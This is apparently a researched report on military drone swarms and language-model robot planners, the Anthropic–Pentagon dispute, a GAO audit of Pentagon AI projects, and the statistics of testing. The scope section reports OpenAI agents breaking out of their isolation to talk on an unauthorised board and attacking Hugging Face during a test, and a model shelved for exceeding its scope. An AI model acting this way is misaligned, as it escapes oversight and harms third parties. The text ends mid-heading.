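Adams and colleagues studied two commanders over 12 shifts. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Neural networks that the researchers had trained on earlier laboratory work converted these readings into workload scores. Software combined these into an overall score every five seconds. An overall score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as too little work.

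Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1 percent) were in the overload range, equivalent to about half an hour in roughly 17 hours. IEEE Spectrum reports overload 3 percent of the time, which is correct as an average, but the share was 16 percent during the visitors' 35 minutes on 16 November.

The individual shifts fit the idea that problems matter more than numbers:

| Shift | Commander | Robots available | Share of scores in overload |
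|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 p.m. | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | First | About 90 physical, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November | Second | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, noon | Second | 81 physical, 30 simulated at the final restart | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 1.30 p.m. | First (second also commanding) | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 0% |

The first commander was overloaded for the highest share of time with 26 simulated robots, on a day when rain kept the team in a hotel conference room. Three days later, with about 90 physical robots, the same commander was almost never overloaded. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. It happened on 17 November, when hardly anything was flying and the second commander was trying to issue orders while the system kept failing.

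Five shifts are too few to separate the effect of the number of robots from the effects of practice, stress and the commander's job that day. Still, the commanders' own accounts agree with the table. The first commander felt "red lined" when having to pick robots by hand because the system could not be trusted to choose them. When the two shared the swarm, the first found it easier, but the second reported more work because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

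The measurements have serious gaps. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which the first commander considered the largest part of the job. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single remotely piloted aircraft. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced the missing readings with random values from a range based on the good ones. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rates, which probably made their physical workload look higher than it was. The 3.1 percent is a rough figure because some of these problems could raise the score and others could lower it.

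Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and practised with it for three to eight hours a week. A soldier with only a short course of training might find it much harder to use. The study also did not compare one commander with two on the same task. Nor did it report the swarm's task completion rate, which matters because a commander can have a comfortable workload while the swarm misses half the tags.

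Other people also did much of the work. Some watched for danger in the field, changed batteries or ran the dispatcher, and one walked through the launch area with a transmitter to revive disabled drones. A colleague told the commander which orders to give. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles on the Northrop Grumman team: a commander, an operator, field support staff, a field operations officer and a "health engineer" who monitored the network and the condition of individual robots. The operator could ask the health engineer to investigate errors or take over single machines, so the operator did not have to provide all the individual attention counted in the arithmetic above, and could hand off much of it.

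Adams was more cautious in The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, describing the work as a first step towards more data and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

### Agreeing despite a faulty member

A swarm could avoid depending on a central computer if its robots made decisions by exchanging messages with their neighbours. If a robot goes silent, the others can simply stop counting it, but a robot that keeps sending wrong information is more dangerous, whether it has a broken sensor or an enemy has taken it over.

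Suppose five drones are trying to agree on a flying height. One has a value of 102 metres and receives 100, 103, 104 and a false 900 from its neighbours. If it takes a plain average of all five values, it gets about 262 metres. If the faulty drone keeps sending 900, the others average it in every round, and the whole group eventually settles on 900.

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a remedy that needs very little computing. The designer chooses F, the maximum number of faulty robots the swarm should tolerate. In each round, every robot looks at the neighbours' values that are higher than its own and discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own.

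With F = 1, the drone at 102 discards 900 and 100. It averages the remaining values, 103, 104 and its own 102, to get 103. It sends this average to its neighbours, and the process repeats until the values converge. The drone discards the valid 100 because it cannot determine which of the two extremes is false.

A cleverer enemy might send 103.9 to avoid the filter. The method does not detect this, but it limits the damage. Suppose a drone keeps a false value that is higher than its own. It must have discarded F values at least as high. At most F drones are faulty, and one of them sent the kept value, so at least one discarded value came from a working drone, and the false value is no higher than that one. The same argument applies to low values, so the working drones' values never leave the range in which they started.

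That guarantee fails if the designer sets F too low. If two neighbours send 900 and the drone discards only one of them, it averages 102, 103 and 900 and gets about 368. The method also can't help if jamming gives every drone the same wrong position, because then there is no outlier to discard.

### Enough connections in the right places

The drones can stay within a safe range without agreeing. To agree, they also need enough connections, because each one ignores some of the values it receives. LeBlanc and colleagues proved exactly how many are enough when up to F members of the network are faulty, the connections stay fixed, and each faulty member sends the same value to every recipient.

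For F = 1, the following must hold for every pair of groups of robots with no member in common. Either every member of one group receives values from at least two robots outside its own group, or at least two robots across both groups do so. The second robot is needed because one of the two may be faulty. The other works properly, and if all its outside neighbours have higher values, it discards only one of those values and keeps another, which pulls it towards the rest of the swarm. For larger F, both minimums of two become F + 1.

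An example from LeBlanc and colleagues shows that a well-connected swarm can fail to agree. It has eight drones in two groups of four, and each drone receives values from the other three in its group and from two in the other group. Five drones would have to disappear before the network could split. One group starts at 100 metres and the other at 200, with F = 2. Every drone in the first group receives 100, 100, 100, 200 and 200. It discards the two highest values, both from the other group, and stays at 100. The second group stays at 200 for the same reason, so the two groups never agree even though no drone is faulty.

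With F = 1, each drone in the first group would keep one of the 200s and move to 120 in the first round, and the second group would move to 180. The groups would then keep getting closer. A designer who prepares for more faulty members than the network can support may therefore split a healthy swarm in two.

A swarm must be better connected to tolerate faulty robots that send different values to different neighbours. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a sufficient condition, which is that for any two separate groups, a robot in at least one group receives values from at least 2F + 1 robots outside its group. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that some networks with only 2F such connections fail.

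These conditions are hard to check. Each robot can be in the first group, the second or neither, so a hundred robots give more than 10⁴⁷ pairs of groups to check one by one. According to *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022), testing a large network for these conditions takes a prohibitive amount of computing. An engineer can instead build a network in a pattern known to satisfy them, but drones that fly behind buildings break the pattern. LeBlanc and colleagues also give conditions for networks that change, though a commander has no practical way to check those while the swarm moves through a town.

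### When every member works as specified

The split swarm is an example of emergent behaviour, which appears in a group although nobody programmed it into any member. Engineers specify how a robot should respond to its surroundings. In a swarm, those surroundings include other robots that are responding to it, so tests of a single robot cannot show how the robots will behave together.

OFFSET's best-documented example was congestion at take-off. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, call launching 250 vehicles from a small area a daunting challenge. Each drone was meant to stop and look for a new route when something blocked its path. That is sensible for one drone near a power line, but when dozens took off together, they blocked one another. Suppose every drone waits until no other is within five metres. If they all start four metres apart, none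 of them moves, even though each is following the rule correctly.

The team usually gave blocked drones time to free themselves. If one stayed blocked, the commander could order a "Nudge", which made it climb a set distance and plan again. On 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander started clearing blockages earlier than usual, which contributed to the overload in the first five minutes. Blockages were the problem that grew most obviously with the size of the swarm, but the simulated robots counted towards that size and could not become blocked.

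A second case was potentially more dangerous. The Raytheon team had designed its software to treat physical and simulated robots identically, which made mixed exercises easy to run. The dispatcher was designed to choose any suitable robot near the task. Both features worked as intended, but together they allowed an order meant for simulated drones to start real ones while safety staff stood nearby. The first commander had to select simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the crew. Better sensors or motors would not have helped, because the software lacked a rule to account for the people near the drones.

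Delays can have a similar effect. The same commander recalled giving orders when the displayed positions were at least half a minute old: "We were flying blind." A drone moving at 5 metres per second travels 150 metres in 30 seconds, so an order that looks sensible on the display may send it through airspace that another drone has since entered.

### Checking the makers' claims

*Drone Swarm Control Solution Demonstrated in DARPA Field Exercise* (Rees, January 2022) reported Raytheon's claim that one operator had controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. In the Fort Campbell records that Adams and colleagues published, no shift with a single commander had that many physical robots. The closest was the 118 planned for 17 November, before the network faults and the wind. The article refers to the programme's fifth exercise, for which Adams and colleagues give no numbers, so the claim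 may describe another occasion. The article also says the system can be controlled "with minimal training", but a study of two of the system's developers cannot support that.

Adams and colleagues were testing their own team's system, so they were not independent either. Their study is still more useful than the company's claim because it reports the crashes, network failures and simulated robots. Outsiders can recalculate its results, and some of those results count against its title.

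Outsiders can check less about more recent cases. The US Navy's failed launch of drone boats in May 2025 resembled a swarm trial, but much of what they know about it comes from the sailors' critical report. Before that night, the operators might have claimed a high ratio of boats to people, but each boat that stopped then needed a crew to tow it.

The Molniya drones that flew as a group to Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, were radio-silent. They could have looked like a swarm from the ground, but six drones running the same program to the same destination would also arrive together without coordinating. If one had crashed on the way, nothing in the published evidence suggests that the others could have detected the loss.

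## Language models in command of robots, and the Anthropic dispute

Commanders in DARPA's swarm trials gave orders by pointing at a virtual building and choosing "Surveil" from a menu. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that would let a commander say what needs doing. Several of the companies that entered make large language models, which are neural networks that are trained on huge amounts of text and can follow instructions and write programs.

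In February, the US company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that such models were not reliable enough to choose targets. The Pentagon considered a model that might refuse a lawful task a risk in itself, and it excluded the company from its supply chain.

### From an order to a movement

Suppose a soldier tells a supply robot to take medicine to the aid post by the bridge and to stay off the main road. A conventional robot would need a list of coordinates. A language model can find the aid post on a map, use route-planning software to find a path that avoids the road, and write out the steps. Each step calls a function that engineers have already written, such as one that drives the robot to a given point. A conventional controller operates the wheels, updating its commands many times a second, while the model may need several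 seconds to produce its next instruction.

If a fallen tree blocks the track, the driving function returns an error message. The model then writes a new plan, perhaps a detour across a field, even though no engineer foresaw the tree. An OFFSET swarm could also replan, but only with tactics its team had prepared. This flexibility also lets the model go wrong in more ways. If the field is flooded, its next plan may use the main road, which would break the soldier's only condition.

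*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into a planner that writes the steps, an executor that carries them out, and a verifier that checks whether each one worked. One model can do all three jobs. The verifier matters because small error rates compound. If each step of a ten-step plan succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the verifier catches every failure and the robot can always try once more, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and the whole plan about 97.5 percent. But some failures can't be retried, such as dropping medicine in a river.

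### The contest for spoken command

The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) asks for software that turns voice, text and touch into instructions for vehicles of any make. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to give commands "through plain language" that states effects, constraints, timing and priorities. He also wanted them to understand at all times what the system was doing and why. Companies would work in short rounds, and any that failed a round would be eliminated.

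The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that SpaceX and xAI entered the contest, which was to last six months and have five phases, from software development to real-world tests. It says the later phases include finding targets and ultimately engaging them. Just Security points out that it is unclear where a planning agent would fall in the Pentagon's weapon categories.

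OpenAI took a narrower part, working with two defence companies on converting spoken commands into instructions, according to Miller's *OpenAI Ventures into Military Tech with Drone Control Challenge* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, although its submission had been among the successful ones.

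A mistake in converting speech can reverse an order. If the software loses the word "not" from "not the school", the drones will search the school even if every later stage works correctly. The software could display its interpretation and wait for the commander to confirm it, much as pilots read back instructions from air traffic control. That takes time, and a commander who has confirmed two hundred correct readbacks may stop reading them, as Patriot crews stopped questioning symbols.

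There is little public evidence of how well any of this works in the field. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement lists aims and prizes but no results. In November Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had announced software that lets one operator control a mixed group of machines in several domains. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and an announcement describes only what software is for. Company demonstrations are little better evidence, since the company picks the task and decides what to publish. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* notes that true military swarming remains largely unproven in combat. Academic researchers have published much better numbers, but these are for robots that tidy rooms and assemble furniture.

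### How often the plans work

Mao and colleagues tested robots in simulated homes with 50 different layouts, using three versions of the control system. The first used a learned controller, InternVLA-A1.5, that converts camera images and a short instruction directly into movements. The second added GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, as a planner. In the third, GPT-6 Astra also wrote its own control programs, used the learned controller when helpful, and checked the results. Scores are out of 100, and most give credit for partial progress, so they are not success rates.

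| What the robot had to do | Learned controller alone | With a planner | With a planner that also writes control code and checks results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what needs doing | 0.7 | 4.0 | 37.2 |
| Pick the right object from context | 10.8 | 40.0 | 73.3 |
| Handle objects | 11.3 | 16.5 | 42.5 |
| Recover from a failure | 23.2 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Cope with disturbances | 44.2 | 44.8 | 50.8 |
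| Complete an open-ended job | 1.0 | 9.1 | 15.4 |

The planner helped most when the task required interpretation, such as deciding which drink would suit a particular guest. It helped least with disturbances, such as somebody moving the coffee machine while the robot was pouring beans into it. That is discouraging for military use, where robots would often have to handle disturbances.

Open-ended jobs, such as preparing dinner without a list of tasks, went badly in every version. The planners often produced sensible instructions, but the robots got stuck carrying them out. In one case, the robot kept attempting the same subtask until time ran out. In a kitchen this only wastes time, but a drone that did the same would run out of battery and come down.

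Mao and colleagues also ran a fully code-based version on a real two-armed robot. Its average over the five narrower abilities fell from 34.2 in simulation to 31.9, and its open-ended score fell from 8.7 to 6.0. The gap between simulation and reality was small, as one would expect, because they had built the simulation from photographs and measurements of a real home. A military force could not measure an enemy's village that carefully before sending in robots.

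The agent then refined its own control tools over ten rounds of practice, and its average rose from 31.0 to 42.3. By then it was using tools it had written itself, so anyone who had tested the first version would have had to test the agent again.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, tested eight agents on 456 hard tasks for simulated arms, hands, humanoids, drones and other robots. Each agent is a language model with software that lets it write and run programs. In the standard setting, the agent receives only the robot's sensor readings and usually cannot restart a task. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 percent of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 24 percent. None of the other five solved much more than 10 percent.

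Most of the tasks also have an easy setting, in which the agent can read the exact position of every object and restart without limit. On those 391 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 77 percent in the easy setting and 30 percent in the standard one. Wang and colleagues then added the two advantages to the standard setting, separately and together. Exact positions raised the success rate from 28 percent (in a fresh baseline run) to 45 percent. Unlimited restarts, which let the agent save its progress and retry only the hard part, raised it to 53 percent, and both advantages together raised it to 68 percent. A robot in the field has neither advantage. Better sensors could give it more accurate positions, but not the restarts, which helped more.

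The models did worse under time pressure. The standard setting pauses the world while the model works out its next move. Wang and colleagues also ran 54 tasks without the pause, and GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 23 to 17, Gemini's from 15 to 5 and Claude's from 10 to 4. Agents nearly always responded by writing a program to control the robot instead of directing each movement themselves. That is sensible, since a drone boat at 22 knots travels more than 100 metres in the ten seconds a model might spend deliberating.

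The 34 percent score does not predict performance on ordinary work, because Wang and colleagues removed tasks that a smaller OpenAI model could already solve, gave each agent one attempt per task, and ran every test in simulation. The drop from the easy setting to the standard one is more informative than either score, because field conditions are similar to the standard setting or harsher.

Jamming adds a problem that neither benchmark covers. The strongest models run in data centres, so a robot that has lost its link has to fall back on a weaker onboard model, with no human able to correct it. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) tested two small models that fit on a laptop. From a single prompt, they produced a complete, valid plan for a service robot only 7 and 17 percent of the time. Splitting the work among a chain of prompts raised this to 33 and 54 percent.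 These rates cover only writing the plan, not carrying it out. One of the two models, Qwen2.5-14B, is old for the field, so newer small models would probably do better.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

A robot's scope is the set of actions its operator has authorised. A robot goes outside its scope if, for example, it takes the main road after a soldier has told it not to. Researchers have induced robots controlled by language models to break their rules, but the most serious evidence on scope comes from software agents that worked on computers in 2026, not from robots.

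In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly intended to learn how the test's scoring software worked, not to steal the answers. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

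Two months later OpenAI dropped its plan to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The account is second-hand, but the decision is significant because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model. GPT-6.1 was the planned successor to the strongest agent in the tests by Wang and colleagues, and its greater skill had evidently not made it more obedient.

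A robot's planner would be the same kind of model as the one running OpenAI's agents, with different functions to call. If a model gets around a restriction on a computer to reach its goal, there is little reason to expect it to respect one when its functions drive motors. Robots would often be supervised less closely, too. OpenAI could at least inspect its agents' records, but a jammed robot transmits nothing until it returns. Using many robots offers no protection either. If more than half of 1,200 agents can take the same forbidden step, a commander with a hundred robots running one model can't assume that a lapse is a fault in one machine.

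The comparison also exaggerates some dangers. The agents were assigned to hack, so attacking a real company was close to what they were meant to do, while a supply robot has no such assignment. A robot is also limited by having one body, a battery and a top speed, and people can see it. The models are still clumsy at controlling bodies, which limits what a disobedient one could do, though a clumsy robot can hurt people by accident.

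Engineers can enforce some physical limits outside the model. For example, run-time assurance can keep a drone inside a geofence whatever commands the planner issues. But OpenAI's agents were also behind a barrier and found a way to communicate across it. A geofence is therefore much safer on a separate processor that the planner cannot reprogram. Even there, it can't enforce an order such as "don't disturb the villagers".

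### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal court's opinion.

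On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at the latest.

Anthropic argued on engineering grounds that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a human, according to PJ Media's opinion column *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The benchmarks and the Hugging Face break-in both came later and support that argument. The arithmetic of Patriot also supports it. Friendly flights far outnumber missiles, so a system that mistakes one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile still produces mostly false alarms. Manufacturers routinely tell customers what a product can't safely do. Anthropic did this openly and in writing, so the Pentagon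 could plan around the limits or buy elsewhere.

The argument has gaps. It is much stronger for a drone hunting trucks near a village than for a gun shooting down missiles over open sea, but the prohibition treats them the same. The surveillance clause rests on privacy, so better models would not remove that objection.

The Pentagon first argues that Congress, the courts and an accountable chain of command are entitled to decide what force is lawful. Voters can replace the people at the top, but they can't replace a company's board. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander would have to know dozens of private rulebooks before giving an order, and a supplier could change its rules between operations.

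The Pentagon could also point to actual failures. PJ Media says the court record describes Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that Anthropic had said one potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a live operation. The refusals over documents are the Pentagon's best evidence, because they had nothing to do with autonomous weapons and a military analyst would call them malfunctions. Anthropic did build a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this work.

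But a lawful use can still be beyond what the software can do. A government's right to decide whether to arm a drone with a language model does not make the model better at recognising a truck. Anthropic's refusal also caused no large immediate loss. On Just Security's reading of Pentagon policy, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, so the refusal did not stop any weapon then in use.

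Both sides accused the model of being unreliable, but Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong thing, while the Pentagon feared that it would not act at all. Testers can measure both kinds of failure. Part of the test by Wang and colleagues pairs hazardous requests with harmless ones of the same kind, and an agent passes only if it refuses the hazardous request and carries out the harmless one. The two sides would have learned more about Claude from a military version of this test than from any contract clause.

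### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first defines a supply chain risk as an adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that the Pentagon had used this law illegally. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she found that the Pentagon wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model.

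The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions. But they noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks, and they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear more of them.

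Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

The majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable. Steptoe explains that the majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It therefore did not find that Claude would fail in an operation or consider whether a language model should choose targets. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

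On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A think tank aligned with President Trump opposed it and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

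According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. By 20 November the full court had not yet decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that it will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

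### The contract clause in NSPM-11

While the lawsuits continued, the White House made its position in the dispute general policy. NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure, mainly through contract clauses, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

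The White House memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. They can end a contract for default, which treats the company as in breach, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The clause also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense writes that the National Security Agency reportedly has such an exception.

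The clause does not name Anthropic or mention restrictions on use, but lawyers read it as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, for example in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). It is less clear how the memorandum applies to a refusal that comes from training. Nobody at the company intervenes when a model declines to summarise an intercepted message, but the user is still prevented from using it.

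The rule has a good military reason, since a unit under fire should not lose its planning software because of a dispute about terms of service. But the maker is the party most likely to discover that a model has begun to exceed its scope, and the quickest way to protect everyone may be to switch the model off. The memorandum requires the maker to get the government's approval first, so the government needs people who can understand the maker's warning and act on it within hours.

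In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the clause settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. He would give that decision to Congress. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, who ran the automation-bias experiment with Lauren Kahn, welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on commanders' responsibility but asks how the United States benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology.

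If Anthropic won in the full court, it would not necessarily regain its contracts. The supply chain label could be removed, but agencies would still be under the memorandum's direction to drop a supplier whose conduct they judged inconsistent with it.

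## The 2026 audit of Pentagon AI projects and the problem of testing machines that change

An agency with full legal control of its software still has to find out whether the software works. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon applies its own AI guidelines. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. The review covers ten of these uses in detail.

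### Ten projects out of 378

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition, in which software searches sensor data for likely targets. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны*, a second-hand account from the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru, gives more detail. It describes sensors to help the Army's XM30 fighting vehicle track drones, target recognition for uncrewed Navy vessels, and a system that lets air and sea drones from different makers work together.

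The auditors compared the projects with the six tenets for responsible AI in a Pentagon memorandum of May 2021. Most of the tenets concern oversight, verification and monitoring, and they are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the document is a memo, not a department instruction.

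Four of the ten officials said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four had not.

The four offices that had found no risks are more worrying than the six that had found some, because any military system carries some risk in use and the six had at least looked for it. Czyz said that some projects were still at an early stage, which might also explain the uncertainty about monitoring. But it is much easier to make a machine record what it does during design than to add this later.

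GAO warns against generalising from these ten answers to the whole department. Even if the auditors had picked the projects at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, or roughly 25 to 250 of the 378 projects. The answers are also old, because officials gave them between June and August 2025, before Hegseth told the department in his January 2026 strategy to put speed first. And a survey of officials can't show whether a machine works, since a project could match all six tenets and still produce a system that mistakes a tractor for a tank. The answers do show gaps, including three projects whose officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system in use.

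### Three posts filled out of ten

Few people are available to help such projects. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for responsible AI, including an ethicist, and by February 2026 it had filled three. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office above them was being reorganised. The council where the services are meant to resolve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so most of the survey took place while it was inactive. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026.

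GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a charter that sets out its members' duties and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed by email to do both. According to KJZZ, it had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication.

The department's response to older recommendations is a better guide. GAO had earlier asked it to assign responsibility for identifying its AI workforce and to set a timeline for doing so. That recommendation and another on defining roles in joint AI work are still open, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to comply.

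### Three thousand clean trials

With all ten posts filled, somebody would still have to show that a given machine rarely fails, and this takes more trials than most people expect. Suppose a drone's software picks the wrong vehicle with probability p each time it is used. If testers run n independent trials, the chance that they see no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Testers who see 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For large n, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

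| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one trial fails, the testers need about 4,700 trials in all to support the same claim. In Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. To show beforehand that the rate was lower than that, the Army would have needed more than 60,000 flights without a friendly aircraft being shot down, more than the coalition flew in the whole war.

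The third row matches the X-62A's 21 flights, during which the safety pilots never had to take over. If the software had been the same on every flight, the upper bound on the takeover rate would be 13 percent. But a version that flew only once before engineers retrained it falls in the first row, where a flight without a takeover rules out only the highest rates.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a team makes 100 test flights a day for 30 days with software that fails only on foggy days, when every flight fails. The team has 3,000 flights but only 30 samples of the weather. If all 30 days were clear, the share of foggy days could still be nearly 10 percent.

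Choosing the test conditions is just as important. If the team flies only in good weather, no number of trials will show how the software performs in fog. Suppose one mission in 20 takes place in fog and the software fails in one foggy mission out of ten. It then fails on at least one mission in 200 overall, five times the rate the testers believe they have ruled out.

### When the machine, or the enemy, changes

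At ten flights a day, 3,000 trials take ten months. Meeting the 24-to-48-hour target that West and colleagues set for updates would require at least 1,500 flights a day.

In practice, engineers reuse some of the test evidence from the previous version. If they replace a radio's software and can show that nothing else depends on it, the old camera trials still count. Retraining a neural network is different because it can change thousands or millions of numbers that all contribute to every decision. Some old abilities may get worse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and nobody can tell from the changed numbers whether this has happened.

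Sometimes testers don't even get a list of what a supplier has changed, so they cannot decide which old results still apply. Bot Mutiny reports that an Air Force respondent to GAO's survey complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

A hundred drones that learn separately while in use are a hundred different systems after a week, and none of them has been through the original trials. If they share what they learn, there is only one new version to test, but all hundred drones will have any mistake it contains.

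The enemy can make the evidence out of date without anyone touching the software. Take a recognition model that really does fail only once in 1,000 times. The enemy then introduces a decoy that fools it half the time, and uses it in a tenth of all encounters:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

The failure rate is now about 1 in 20. The rule of three assumes that conditions in use resemble those in the trials, and an enemy has good reason to make them different. An enemy who finds a method that works will repeat it. Marines got past a surveillance system by hiding under cardboard boxes, and they needed it to fail only when they used a box, however rarely it failed otherwise.

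### What the rules require after a change

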